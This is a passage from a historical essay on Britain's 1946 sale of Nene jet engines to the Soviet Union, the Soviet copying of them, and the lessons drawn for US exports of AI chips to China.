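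Rolls-Royce did go on to develop better engines, including the Avon, and even Low told the Commons that Britain had gone on to develop engines along other lines. But the RAF had no Avon-powered fighters in its squadrons until 1954, while Soviet squadrons, according to Low, had MiG-15s by October 1949. The fighter that could match the MiG over Korea was American. The Air Ministry had compared Rolls-Royce's future engines with Soviet engines, but the aircraft each air force already had were what counted in a war.

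A leader's next generation of technology can also fail, as the Comet did. Rivals overtook Britain in jet airliners without needing to copy its designs, while it spent years fixing the metal fatigue that caused the crashes.

Nvidia has a better record on timing. Its newer Blackwell chips were already on the market when Trump allowed the H200 to go to China, and by November 2026 it had shipped the next generation, Vera Rubin. But a buyer can use an H200 at once, whereas the Soviets took time to copy the Nene, which gave Rolls-Royce time to move on. To stay ahead while selling chips, the United States therefore has to add computing power faster than its sales add to China's. That was easy with deliveries of 10,000 chips at a time, but would be harder with the hundreds of thousands that Washington was prepared to license.

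## The view that use can be sold while the method is kept back

On this view, a government can let a rival use a technology while keeping back the means of making it, so it need not choose between refusing the rival's order and filling it. The form of a transfer therefore matters more than whether one takes place.

The idea has a long history in American export policy. From 1949 the United States and its allies limited what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. In 1976 the Bucy Report, on which the Defense Department based a new list of critical technologies, argued that "technology is not science and it is not products". By technology it meant the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the Cold War controls, describes how American officials then turned their attention from finished goods, such as computers and heavy trucks,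 to the ability to make them. Jet engines got similar treatment in 1976, when Pratt & Whitney wanted to develop an airliner engine with three European firms. According to Scowcroft and Seidman (1976), in *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement*, President Ford's senior advisers all supported an option under which the government would have to approve any new technology that went into later versions.

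An appendix to a 1991 National Academies report places the critical technology of airliners and their engines in design, materials and manufacturing processes, not in the finished product. The report's panel did not adopt this view as a finding. The appendix also recommended sharp cuts to the controls on commercial engines, so its view of where the secrets lay suited exporters. The Nene is an awkward case for that view, because Soviet engineers copied the finished product.

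In 1946 Britain sold the Soviet Union Nene engines but not the method of making them, and it treated the United States differently. On 26 June it signed an agreement on the American government's use of British jet-engine drawings, designs and inventions, according to the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Contract between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1946). A few weeks later it refused Moscow the manufacturing rights. But Britain had no control over the engines once they were delivered. In March 1951, with MiG-15s fighting in Korea, a Conservative asked Strauss whether he knew what use the Soviet Union was making of them, and Strauss replied, "I have not myself" (Hansard).

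### The promise of no military use

Several popular accounts, including Beccia's and one in The National Interest, say that Britain sold the Nenes on the condition that the Soviet Union not use them for military purposes. Neither of these two quotes a contract, a letter or a minute.

The parliamentary record gives good reason to doubt the story of a Soviet promise. Ministers were attacked over the sale for years, and a promise would have helped them explain it. Yet neither Strauss nor Freeman mentioned one when Donner questioned them, nor did Strauss in November 1948, when Sir Waldron Smithers, a Conservative, asked him to sell no more "munitions of war" (Hansard). Three days later another member spoke of engines supplied "to the Soviet Air Force". Wilson corrected him about the trade agreement but not about that description (Hansard). In 1951 the British Embassy in Washington answered Senator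 Kem by pointing to the secret list, again without mentioning a promise, according to *Attack On Britain By U.S. Senator*.

The sale's critics did not mention a Soviet promise about the engines either, although a broken one would have helped their case. In March 1951 Henry Strauss, a Conservative, reminded the minister that Britain had just sent Moscow a note complaining that the Soviet Union had disregarded the Anglo-Soviet Treaty since the end of the war. He asked how selling the engines fitted with that complaint, without mentioning a promise about them. When Birch confirmed the copying that November, no one accused Moscow of breaking its word (Hansard).

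A civilian-only condition would also have made little sense in 1946, when no civil aircraft flew on Nenes. The first to do so, a converted Vickers Viking, flew in April 1948, after the last engine had reached the Soviet Union. Perhaps a Soviet negotiator gave a spoken assurance that later writers turned into a term of the sale, or one of the contracts, if it survives, contains a clause that ministers chose not to mention. Neither would have restrained Moscow much, since Britain could not check how Soviet engineers used the engines.

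### The royalty claim

Rolls-Royce fared no better when it later asked for money. Accounts usually put its claim at about £200 million (£207 million in some versions), though the origin of the figure is unclear. In February 1977 Winston Churchill, a Conservative MP and grandson of the wartime prime minister, asked how much Moscow owed on the 100,000 copied Nenes and Derwents he said it had sold to 21 air forces (Hansard). If both numbers are right, the company wanted roughly £2,000 an engine. But Churchill was making a political point, and the minister neither confirmed nor disputed his count. In March Churchill asked whether the Foreign Office and the Department of Industry were working together to help Rolls-Royce recover the money. The minister replied that the company had not asked for help (Hansard (1977)).

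The claim failed because Britain had refused to license manufacture, which left Rolls-Royce with no agreement that set a royalty, and because the company had no practical way to make the Soviet government pay one. Refusing the licence protected the drawings, but it also left Rolls-Royce with a weaker claim than a licensor would have had once the Soviets had copied the engine.

An agreement did not guarantee prompt payment either. In April 1950 an MP asked what the United States had paid since September 1945 for using the designs and patents of Power Jets, the state-owned company that held much of Britain's early jet work. "No payment has yet been made", Freeman answered (Hansard (1950)). He added that the government was negotiating, as it could with an ally.

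### The rules for the Comet's engines

Churchill's government devised a much stricter scheme for the Comet's Avon engines. The Foreign Office was relaxed about customers. Philip de Zulueta, one of its officials, wrote that it was "simply not concerned who the buyer is", provided that the buyer was not a Communist country. Other officials were more careful. The intelligence committee discussed the export of axial engines in 1953, at a meeting that also dealt with the MiG-15, according to the Cabinet Office's *Loss of Bacteriological Warfare (Defence) Committee Papers* (1953). Security staff thought that British factories could protect manufacturing knowledge well enough, but that the risk abroad would depend on the country and on who ran the airline.

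Smithsonian magazine lists five safeguards that a Cabinet committee settled on. No aircraft powered by the engine or carrying one could fly to or over Communist territory. The danger was real, because Soviet engineers had copied B-29s that came down in Siberia in emergencies. For the engine's first 18 months in service, British technicians had to do all the scheduled maintenance on British territory, which kept foreign mechanics from opening the engine while it was new. The time limit suggests that ministers wanted to delay a copy and did not expect to prevent one permanently.

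The government would also screen all engine maintenance staff overseas. The remaining two safeguards covered spare engines, which are the easiest to steal because they are not in use. Spares had to travel in British ships and stay in British territory unless a foreign airport had an essential need for one. At a foreign airport, the spare had to be kept in a building that the British owned and supervised. Officials considered chaining these spares to the floor and giving the only key to someone at the British embassy, but decided that this was excessive.

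Under these rules an airline could use a fast, quiet aircraft, but the maker would keep custody of the engine whenever anyone opened or stored it. The maker could also monitor how the airline used the engine and eventually ground the aircraft by refusing maintenance. Britain reserved no such rights in 1946, when it sent the Soviet Union the engines with their normal maintenance spares (Hansard).

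### Why Washington still objected

American officials did not trust airlines to carry out the rules. They did not want American security to depend on companies that had to make money, such as BOAC, the British state airline, or Air France. Americans would also have suffered most from a single leak, because Soviet bombers with engines like the Avon might have been able to hit the United States and fly home, while Britain earned the foreign currency. The rules covered maintenance and spares, but they left an obvious gap in protecting the four engines on an airliner's wings during its many nights at foreign airports.

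The Americans also claimed a legal right to decide, citing the Burns-Templer Agreement of 1949 and arguing that the Avon had come partly out of American help. According to *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000), the dispute lasted nearly two years and centred on whether joint work on engines let Washington dictate British export policy. Lord Alexander, Churchill's Minister of Defence, warned that if Britain accepted the claim, it would need American agreement before its own airlines could fly the new Comets.

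British officials responded by criticising American exports. The Pentagon was planning to sell advanced fighters with axial engines to air forces across western Europe, and British analysts thought some of those forces were full of Communist sympathisers. They saw a "definite risk" that the Soviets would get an engine from France, and thought a leak from Italy or Denmark almost inevitable. One said it would be safer to land a Comet in Red Square. The Americans replied that they were arming the free world while the British were only after profit, which did not answer the point about leaks. But the argument also weakened Britain's own case, because if a NATO air force could not guard an engine, it was harder to believe that an airline's ground staff could. Security then depended entirely on the British technicians and the locked buildings.

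The scheme was never tested, because Britain grounded the Comet before the exports could begin. Sales to airlines also couldn't have shown how to sell to a rival, since Britain had ruled out Communist buyers and the safeguards were meant to stop an engine reaching Moscow through someone else. Applying them to the Soviet order of 1946 would have meant British technicians servicing Soviet fighters, which Moscow would surely have refused.

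### Renting AI instead of selling it

Unlike an aircraft engine, an AI model can be used without being handed over to the customer. A company that offers remote access can record its customers' requests and close their accounts. In *Structured access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should offer controlled use of a model through the cloud instead of handing out software that runs on the customer's machines. Developers could then restrict what people did with the model, and users would find it harder to modify or reverse-engineer. Shevlane was mainly worried about misuse in general, not competition between states, but Britain failed to prevent reverse engineering when it sold the Nene in 1946.

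Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made a similar case for computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that companies renting out AI chips identify their customers, much as banks do. They argued that rules on remote access are more precise than controls on buying chips, because a government can limit the amount of computing and suspend it at any time. They also wanted to close loopholes that let foreign companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The paper therefore supports renting as something a government can supervise, but it does not recommend that American companies rent to China.

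The Biden administration put part of the idea into a rule in January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but let approved American cloud companies build data centres in much of the world if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

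The licences for selling H200s to China give Washington some of the same control. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) notes that the Commerce Department can set the number of chips and an expiry date, and can revoke a licence at will. He thought Washington should release the chips slowly and use each shipment as leverage. It had already done this in the Middle East. Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates vast quantities of chips in May 2025, but six months later the department had approved only 35,000.

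That control applies only to chips that have not yet left. Phillips-Robins concedes that the American government will struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China. Revoking a licence, like Britain's ban in March 1948, prevents further deliveries but does not recover earlier ones. By contrast, a company that rents out its computers can cut off a customer who is already using them.

A seller can keep some hold over equipment by controlling its maintenance, as in the Comet scheme. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the second Trump administration has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop staff of the chip-equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing their machines in Chinese factories. But an AI chip in a data centre needs far less attention from its maker than a 1950s jet engine did, so the threat to withhold service is weaker.

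Renting also leaves the customer dependent on a supplier that can switch the service off. A government that rationed purchases of American chips to avoid dependence has even more reason to be wary of rented ones. And renting protects the seller only if it, or someone it trusts, runs the computers. Chinese companies have reportedly rented banned Nvidia chips in large data centres in Malaysia and other nearby countries, from operators who had no duty to tell Nvidia or the US government how the chips were used.

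## How many years the engines saved the Soviet programme

The British government's figure of about two years came from Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Supply, who told the Commons in April 1953 that the sale had "undoubtedly" cut Britain's technical lead in these engines by that much. When Shinwell pressed him, he said it had given Moscow "two years' development work" (Hansard, 1953). Sandys spoke as if the two statements meant the same thing, but the time the Soviets saved can differ by years from the reduction in Britain's lead.

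### Lead and time saved

A lead is the time since the leader first had what the rival has now. If Soviet factories in 1949 could build an engine as good as Britain's best of 1946, Britain led by three years. Time saved is how much sooner the rival reached a capability because of the transfer. Historians can work out a lead from events that happened, but to work out time saved they have to estimate when the rival would have reached the capability without the transfer.

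Low gave the figures behind the two years in his speech that June. Officials had estimated that Britain led the Soviet Union by about five years in jet engines in 1946. By 1949, according to Hansard, he said the lead had shrunk to "three years or less in this type of engine". Neither minister said who had made the estimate, or how. The first figure covers jet engines in general, while the second covers only the centrifugal type that the Soviets had copied. Britain's lead in axial engines probably fell by less.

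The dates of the engines fit Low's second figure fairly well. Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene in October 1944. Soviet engineers first ran the RD-500, their copy of the Derwent V, on 31 December 1947, according to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*. *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*, by Sobolev and Khazanov, two historians of Soviet aviation, dates production of the RD-45, the copy of the Nene, to 1948. The RD-45 therefore probably first ran between three and four years after the Nene. The gap depends on which milestones are compared. Low said that the Soviets were building the engine in quantity by October 1949, five years after the Nene's first run, but that compares a prototype with mass production.

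Low's figures imply that the Soviet Union reached Britain's 1946 standard in 1949, three years behind. The time the engines saved is the lead Britain would have had without the sale minus those three years. If the lead would have stayed at five years, the Soviet Union would have reached that standard in 1951, so the sale saved two years. If Soviet engineers would have narrowed the lead to four years by themselves, the sale saved one year, and if the lead would have widened to six, the sale saved three. If they would have narrowed it to three by themselves, the sale saved nothing, even though Britain's lead fell by two years. Sandys's two statements agree only if the lead would have stayed at five years without the sale.

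There are reasons to think it would have moved. Drawing on Soviet defence industry and Red Army files in Moscow, the economic historian Mark Harrison found in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004) that by 1945 Arkhip Lyulka, the leading Soviet turbojet designer, was roughly where the British inventor Frank Whittle had been in 1939, with an engine ready to test on the ground but not to fly. That is a gap of six years, close to Low's five.

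Much of the gap came from neglect. Harrison estimates that the Soviet Union spent no more than about $10 million on jet propulsion for aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s, while Germany spent some $200 million on the V-1 flying bomb alone. Lyulka's first engine was 70% complete when Germany invaded in June 1941, and the aircraft ministry stopped the work within three weeks. His team went to the Urals to improve tank engines. In the Russian engine journal Dvigatel (1999), Lev Berne and Vladimir Perov say they think a Soviet turbojet could have appeared two and a half to three years earlier if the ministry had supported it. They admire Lyulka and may be generous to him, but Harrison's files also record the wartime shutdown.

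That neglect was over by 1946. The ministry's plan for 1947 listed 48 aero-engine projects, 38 of them for jets or rockets, with a deadline for each. The government also began offering designers large prizes, and in 1948 Lyulka personally received 600,000 roubles, a hundred times his monthly pay in 1946. Soviet designers also knew that jet engines worked, which nobody had known for certain in the 1930s. A programme growing this quickly might well have closed part of the gap unaided. But Soviet industry could not yet make good alloys for turbine blades, and Rolls-Royce was about to move on to the newer Avon.

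### What Soviet engineers had without the Nene

The estimate therefore depends on how the other engines available to Soviet designers compared with the Nene's 5,000 pounds of thrust.

| Engine | Origin | Thrust in pounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-10 | Copy of the Junkers Jumo 004 | About 2,000 | About 25 hours between overhauls |
| RD-20 | BMW 003, captured and then copied | About 1,800 | 10 hours for captured engines, 50 for Soviet-built ones |
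| BMW 003C | Uprated by German engineers in the Soviet Union | 2,300 | 25 hours at full thrust, later 50 |
| TR-1 | Lyulka's own design | 2,900 | Never in regular service |
| Jumo 012B | Developed by German engineers in the Soviet Union | About the same as the Nene | Failed in hour 94 of a 100-hour test |

The Soviets used copies of German engines before they had British ones. The Yak-15, with one RD-10, and the MiG-9, with two RD-20s, both flew on 24 April 1946, months before Britain licensed any engine, and entered service around the end of that year. Afterburner's *24 April 1946* calls the MiG-9 little more than an experimental design. According to Weapons and Warfare, the captured BMW engines needed an overhaul every 10 hours, until a factory in Kazan extended this to 50. German engineers then uprated the BMW. It could run for 100 hours at its normal thrust, but at the higher setting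 its turbine blades failed after 25 hours because a Soviet alloy had replaced the German one. Sobolev and Khazanov write that an engine of this power was already of little interest in 1947.

Lyulka's TR-1 looked more promising. Early in 1946 the government ordered an engine of 3,500 pounds' thrust from him, and he had one running by July or August. It passed its state tests on 3 March 1947, and Stalin sent a congratulatory telegram. On 3 August, Stalin watched three types of aircraft powered by TR-1s fly over Moscow, according to Dvigatel. But the engine gave less thrust than planned and burned more fuel, and *Lyulka S-18 / TR-1* (2025) attributes the cancellation of the Il-22, the first Soviet jet bomber, to the engine. The Su-11, a fighter with two TR-1s, finished its factory trials in April 1948, but its engines were still inadequately developed, according to *Sukhoi Su-11 (I)* (2025).

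Two TR-1s together gave more thrust than one Nene, so in principle Soviet designers could have used pairs of weaker engines, but these would have been much heavier. A single TR-1 weighed about 1,950 pounds, according to Pioneer in *What if the Soviet Union did not recieve RR Derwent & Nene turbojets*, an aviation forum thread. Two would have weighed about 3,900 pounds, against 1,600 for a Nene. The MiG-15 prototype weighed only about 7,450 pounds empty.

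The German engineers had the best substitute for the Nene. In October 1946 Stalin had nearly 3,000 German rocket and aviation specialists deported to the Soviet Union, and 662 Germans were soon working at an engine plant near Kuybyshev, on the Volga. They brought the Jumo 012, a large axial engine that Junkers engineers had already built in Germany. By the summer of 1948, after many changes, they had five prototypes of a new version, the 012B. One broke a compressor bearing after 28 hours in June and had cracked blades a month later. Late that year the 012B broke a turbine blade six hours before the end of its 100-hour state test.

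The ministry then dropped the 012B, although it was close to success, because the RD-45 was going into production with nearly the same thrust. The 012B weighed one and a half times as much as the RD-45, which would have added some 800 pounds to a MiG-15, more than a tenth of its empty weight, and slowed its climb. Still, the 012B suggests that the Soviet Union could have had an engine of the Nene's power without Britain. If the engineers had cured the blade trouble in 1949, a heavier MiG-15 might have appeared a year or two after the real one.

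If they had not, the Soviet air force would have had to wait for the axial engines of another Soviet designer, Alexander Mikulin. A contributor to Pioneer's thread traces these from an unreliable engine flown in 1948 to those of the Tu-16 bomber and the MiG-19 fighter, which both first flew in 1952. The MiG-19 flew more than four years after the MiG-15. These dates suggest a reasonable lower limit of one year for the time saved and an upper limit of four. The British figure of two years is plausible but unproven. Placha Hetman reports a claim on British internet forums that the Soviet Union would have needed at least five years to develop an engine of the Nene's size, which is probably too long, since Mikulin's engines were flying by then. The broken blades of 1948 make it hard to believe that the engines taught the Russians nothing new, as Woodburn's experts held, and so saved no time.

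A Soviet agent might also have obtained a Nene or its drawings without the sale, as Shinwell argued. Harrison, whose study ends in 1946, found no sign in the files that spies had learned anything about foreign progress in jet engines, and he says that anything they did learn did not reach the designers. Placha Hetman says that Soviet intelligence did get documentation on the British engines to them, but cites no source. France was to build Nenes under licence, so an agent there might eventually have succeeded. A theft in 1948 or 1949 would have shortened the delay but probably not removed it, because the Soviets would have started copying a year or two later than they did.

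### The dates of the MiG-15, and whose engine it flew on

The first MiG-15 prototype flew on 30 December 1947, according to This Day in Aviation. Low told the Commons that the Russians had a prototype in July 1948. He didn't say that it first flew then, and July may be when British intelligence was sure the prototype existed.

The first prototype very probably flew on an imported Nene, although Placha Hetman says it used an RD-45F, a version of the Soviet copy. Low said that it used the Rolls-Royce Nene and spoke separately of the copy that went into production, and This Day in Aviation also lists the flight under the Nene Mk I. Placha Hetman's dates for two other fighters suggest that they too first flew on imported engines. The Yak-25 flew two months before the first run of the RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent. The La-15 prototype flew on 8 January 1948, eight days after that run,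 which is hardly long enough to test a new engine and install it in an aircraft. Soviet designers also tried imported Nenes in older aircraft. According to *MiG-9 single engine variants*, they replaced the two engines of a MiG-9 with a single Nene late in 1947, then cancelled the project in favour of the MiG-15.

Mikoyan's bureau tested its new swept-wing fighter with imported Nenes while Soviet factories were still learning to build the RD-45, their copy of the engine. The purchase therefore saved time on the airframe as well as on the engine. Britain's two-year estimate was about engines, so it may leave out some of the time saved on the airframe.

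Low writes that MiG-15s were in Soviet squadrons by October 1949. A contributor to Pioneer's thread dates the first MiG-15 regiment to 22 February 1949 and says that three factories built 729 of the aircraft that year. He cites no document, but his figures for each factory are precise, and his date is compatible with Low's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *MiG-15*, the first battle between jets took place on 8 November 1950, when an American pilot in an F-80 shot down a MiG-15.

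Bevin warned that the Soviets would copy the engines within three to five years. They were running a copy within two years of his warning and mass-producing it after about three, at the early end of his forecast.

### Moving the dates

To show what a delay would have meant, this table moves all the MiG-15's dates later by the same amount and compares them with the armistice that ended the Korean War on 27 July 1953. It uses Low's date for the squadrons.

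| Delay | Prototype flies | In squadrons by | First combat over Korea | War remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 1947 | October 1949 | November 1950 | 32 months |
| One year | December 1948 | October 1950 | November 1951 | 20 months |
| Two years | December 1949 | October 1951 | November 1952 | 8 months |
| Three years | December 1950 | October 1952 | November 1953 | None |

On this reckoning, a delay of a little over two years and eight months would have kept the MiG-15 out of the war. A two-year delay, the British estimate, would have left it eight months of fighting. Even a one-year delay would have let the B-29s fly by day for at least a year longer with little to fear from enemy fighters, because the MiGs would not have appeared until about two weeks after the raid on Namsi.

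But a delay in the aircraft need not have delayed combat by as long. Soviet squadrons had MiG-15s at least 13 months, and perhaps 21, before the first jet battle, whose timing depended on China's entry into the war. If the squadrons had received their aircraft a year later, in October 1950, Moscow could still have sent MiGs that November, but fewer of them and with less practised pilots. With a two-year delay, the MiGs could have reached the war in the autumn of 1951 and fought for about 21 months. They would have missed the war only if the squadrons had received them three years and nine months late, after July 1953.

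For any given delay, the true effect lies somewhere between the two calculations. If the engines saved one to four years, the sale almost certainly gave Moscow more MiG-15s in Korea and very probably got them there earlier in the war. Moscow would have had none there without the sale only if the time saved was near the upper end of that range, where the evidence is thinnest. While waiting for the MiG-15, the Soviet Union would also have sent other aircraft, perhaps MiG-9s or a heavier fighter with German-designed engines, and the Americans would have had an easier time against those.

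### Whether the Nene held back Soviet axial engines

The Nene could have helped the Soviet programme in 1949 but set it back later if engineers gave up better engines to copy it, as Wigg suggested and Low denied. The best evidence for Wigg is the 012B, which he could not have known about. The ministry abandoned this large axial engine late in 1948, six hours short of passing its test, because it had the RD-45. Harrison adds that Soviet industry did not develop its copies of the German engines any further, but their weakness is probably enough to explain that.

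Engel notes that Soviet bombers still lacked advanced axial engines in the early 1950s. That gap worried Washington during the Comet dispute, and it would fit Wigg's argument too.

The German engineers' later work, however, does not fit the idea that the Nene diverted them from jets to turboprops, which use a gas turbine to turn a propeller. A deputy minister had proposed the turboprop on 6 December 1946, because calculations showed that it would give bombers a much longer range. A government decree made it the engineers' task in March 1947, before the Soviets had built a copy of the Nene. The work led to the NK-12, a 12,000-horsepower engine that went into the Tu-95 strategic bomber, a threat to the West. According to Sobolev and Khazanov, the designers could raise the temperature in this engine thanks to a new heat-resistant version of Nimonic, the British alloy that had impressed the Soviet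 visitors in 1946. If the engines sold to Moscow helped Soviet metallurgists to make the alloy, the sale sped up the development of this axial engine.

Soviet designers also kept working on axial jets. Lyulka won a Stalin Prize for 1948, of a higher class than the one he had won the year before, though he did not have a production engine ready until 1954 or 1955. Mikulin's engine for the Tu-16 flew in 1952, so he must have been developing it while the factories were copying the Nene. The Tu-16 was very probably among the bombers that flew over Red Square in May 1954. In eight years Soviet industry had moved from poor copies of German engines to engines that seemed to outdo the Avon, so the Nene is unlikely to have seriously diverted work from axial jets. It ended work on one German jet engine, but there is no sign that it stopped work on any Soviet one.

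### Records that could narrow the estimate

The Moscow archives probably hold enough to narrow the range of one to four years. Harrison used three of them: the State Economics Archive, the State Military Archive and the State Archive of the Russian Federation. The most useful document may be the 1947 engine plan in the Economics Archive, which gives the technical targets and deadline for every project. A historian could compare these with the results of the engines designed without British technology to see how late such engines usually ran. If the 012B was typical and ran about a year late, the lower end of the range would look more likely.

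The ministry's reports on the 012B, some of which Sobolev and Khazanov quote, might also show whether engineers thought in late 1948 that they could fix the turbine blades. If so, the Soviet Union was perhaps months from a substitute, but if they thought the alloys were not good enough, it might have been years away.

On the British side, the document behind the five-year lead is missing. It should be among the papers of the Ministry of Supply or the intelligence committees, and would show which engines officials compared and whether they had considered how the Soviets would have done without the sale. Sandys and Low gave no sign that anyone had.

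France is a useful comparison because it also developed the BMW 003 into a fighter engine, the Atar. The time that took would suggest how long it took to develop the German designs in a country with better access to Western alloys. But France was also building the Nene, so its engineers were under less pressure to finish the Atar quickly than Soviet engineers would have been if Britain had refused to sell the Nene to Moscow.

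## What Soviet industry had to supply to copy the engines

By the spring of 1947 Soviet engineers had the first British engines and a secret order to copy them without a licence. They lacked the drawings, the production data and the recipe for the turbine blades, so they had to work these out themselves. *Klimov* (Sukhanovsky, 2012), a biography of Vladimir Klimov, the designer who led the work, gives the fullest account. The engine company named after Klimov approved the book, and its tone is admiring throughout. But much of it consists of recollections by engineers who worked for him, and several of them describe what went wrong.

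### Practice on other engines

Klimov had copied engines before. In the 1930s his bureau learned to build a French piston engine, the Hispano-Suiza 12Y, under licence, and then developed it into the M-105, which according to Sukhanovsky powered 90% of Soviet fighters during the war. In 1945 the bureau copied the German Jumo 004 as the RD-10. Klimov told his engineers to sketch every part and to cut one open only if they had an identical spare.

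Soviet engineers finished the drawings of the Junkers engine in less than a month, but building the copy took much longer. They still did not know the tolerances, which are how far each part can vary from its intended size and still work. For example, they could not tell how wide Junkers had meant the gap between the turbine blades and the casing to be, and the turbine's efficiency depends heavily on that gap.

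### From crates to drawings

In mid-1946, before Klimov's designers had a Nene, he brought them a few journal articles and a photograph of the engine in cross-section. From these they began to design an engine with a third more thrust than the Nene, which became the VK-1. Because the Nene was on the open list, published material was enough for a first design, which they revised after studying real engines.

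Sukhanovsky writes that the engines reached Plant 45 in Moscow by the end of 1946. That agrees with what ministers told the Commons about the first deliveries, and supports the view that ten Nenes went first. But his date also covers the Derwents, which probably came the following spring. On 27 February 1947 the aviation minister put Klimov in charge of the drawings for both engines. His new bureau in Leningrad was still short of staff and equipment, so nine of its designers went to Moscow to work with engineers from other plants. B. N. Kuznetsov, who led one of the bureau's design teams, recalled that they finished in two months.

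The engineers took the engines apart, measured them, analysed the metals and ran engines on a test stand. This used up six Nenes, about a quarter of those Britain sold. Converting inches into millimetres was easy, but setting the tolerances was again hard, because measuring a shaft did not show what range of sizes Rolls-Royce would have accepted. Too much play between two parts left the engine short of its calculated performance, and too little caused faults. To set the tolerances, the engineers relied on what they knew from piston engines.

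Some designers wanted to improve the Nene as they copied it. Klimov told them to "do everything with absolute precision, as on the original" until they had gained experience. When Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot and the nephew of the aircraft designer, asked him whether the RD-45 differed from the Nene, Klimov replied that the plate on the front of the British engine read "Nene" and the plate on his read "RD-45".

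The RD-500, the copy of the Derwent V, shows why he was strict. Its engineers changed the fuel, speed-control and starting systems. In tests soon after its first run, the fuel burned unevenly and cracked the combustion chambers. Placha Hetman blames the simplified fuel system for the uneven burning. The RD-500 did not pass its state test, a 100-hour run that cleared an engine for service, until September 1948.

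Informants also described Plant 45 to American intelligence. One of them, cited in the CIA's *Aircraft Plant No. 45 in Moscow* (1952), saw two crates marked "Rolls Royce" there, apparently in the summer of 1948. He reported that the plant had tested jet engines day and night since mid-1947, and that explosions sometimes interrupted the tests. The plant also worked on axial engines, so the explosions may not have involved the Nene.

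The CIA's *Aircraft Engine Plant No. 45 in Moscow* (1950) reports that the plant stopped making turbine wheels for its old engine, installed large new punching machines and closed the workshops to the prisoners of war who had worked in them, apparently between September and December 1948. The new engine was probably the RD-45, which Soviet factories were building in quantity by the following October. The 1952 report also mentions German, Swedish and American machinery, some of it from the Junkers works, so Soviet industry did not supply everything. The CIA had not evaluated either report, and both informants may have misunderstood what they saw.

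### What the visits and the spies may have added

According to Sukhanovsky, the British showed the delegation of December 1946 their workshops, some drawings and the machining of the compressor wheel. Pavel Adamovich, a compressor specialist from Klimov's bureau, studied the instructions and the manufacture of the main assemblies. Sukhanovsky adds that the hosts showed only what they chose to, and that nobody can learn such complicated work at a glance. He dismisses as a factory tale the story that Klimov dropped handkerchiefs on the workshop floor to pick up metal shavings. That story resembles the British one about soft-soled shoes.

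His account of the trip does not mention the training course at Derby, which may not have taken place. The course would have covered only maintenance and repair, so engineers who attended would have become better at running the engines and taking them apart, but would not have learned how to make a turbine blade.

The claims that the Soviet Union obtained technical documentation are weaker still. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that it came with the engines, while Placha Hetman says that Soviet intelligence obtained it. Neither cites a document. The museum may mean the operating and maintenance manuals that buyers normally got. Soviet engineers probably did not have the manufacturing drawings, because they took two months and used six engines to work out the dimensions.

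Sukhanovsky's book suggests that some data did reach Moscow. He writes that the British had run 10,000 airflow tests on compressor and turbine blades of different shapes, and that Soviet institutes and factories made wide use of the results. He does not explain how they obtained this data. Rolls-Royce may have published some of it, or spies may have taken it. It would have helped designers of new engines more than factories building exact copies.

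### Why the blades were the hard part

A turbine blade sits in very hot gas while its rotation pulls it outward. At the Nene's speed of about 12,300 revolutions a minute, a blade 30 centimetres from the shaft pulls on the wheel with a force some 50,000 times its weight. If the blade weighed 100 grams, the force would be about five tonnes.

Under such a load, hot metal creeps, meaning it stretches slowly and permanently even though the load is too small to deform it at once. Sukhanovsky describes creep in the Jumo 004, whose blades worked at over 700°C. Once they had stretched by a certain amount, the engine needed replacing. A blade that stretches too far can hit the casing and wreck the turbine.

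The British used Nimonic 80, a nickel alloy with about 20% chromium and small amounts of titanium and aluminium. It is a superalloy, and superalloys work closer to their melting point than any other widely sold class of metals (Sims, 1984, *A History of Superalloy Metallurgy for Superalloy Metallurgists*). *Creep Resisting Alloys for Aircraft Gas Turbines*, a 1962 article, dates the manufacture of the first Nimonic alloy to about 1942, when Frank Whittle was developing his engine. British metallurgists therefore had about five years' experience with these alloys when Soviet engineers began to copy the engines.

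A laboratory can find an alloy's composition by analysing a blade, but the composition alone does not stop creep. The maker has to heat Nimonic 80 until the titanium and aluminium dissolve, cool it, and then hold it at a lower temperature, where they combine with some of the nickel to form very fine particles. These particles block the movement inside the metal that causes creep, but they block it much less if they grow too coarse. The result depends on details that a list of percentages doesn't include: the temperatures, the time at each one, the purity of the metal and how it is forged.

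Some of the knowledge Soviet industry needed was no longer secret. In April 1946, *Alloys Beat the Heat* in Scientific American reported that industry could now read about the compositions of jet-engine alloys and the methods of forming them, which had been secret during the war. But a factory using a published method still has to work out how to get consistent results with its own furnaces and ores. Russian metallurgists were still studying how to process these alloys decades later. *The Effect of Quenching Temperature on the Structure and Properties* (Lomberg, Letnikov and colleagues, 2016) examines how the temperature before rapid cooling affects blades of EI437B, a Soviet nickel alloy that dates from the first generations of jet engines.

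Soviet metallurgists found an alloy, KhN 80T, that was as strong as Nimonic 80 at high temperatures but stretched much faster under sustained load. Inspectors rejected about 30% of the RD-500's blades because new grains had formed in the metal during manufacture. Even blades that passed inspection stretched in service and damaged the turbine.

Placha Hetman calls the rejected blades castings, but this is probably a loose word for forged blanks. According to *Heat-Resistant Alloys and Steels* (2012), a history by the Russian aviation materials institute VIAM, the British stamped their blades from Nimonic 80, and the institute developed its first production alloys for cast blades only in the 1960s. The fault also suggests forging, since new grains usually form when metal is heated after hammering or pressing. The RD-500's makers may still have tried casting early on.

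Stepan Mikoyan, who did his practical training at a factory that built the RD-45, also thought the blade alloy was the hardest part of copying the engines. His colleagues there told him that factories in England kept secret the workshops that made the alloy and finished the blades, whereas Soviet factories kept the assembly shop secret. If that was true, Rolls-Royce had guarded the workshops that mattered most for copying the engines, which would also explain why the British were willing to let Soviet inspectors watch final assembly.

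### Learning to build them in quantity

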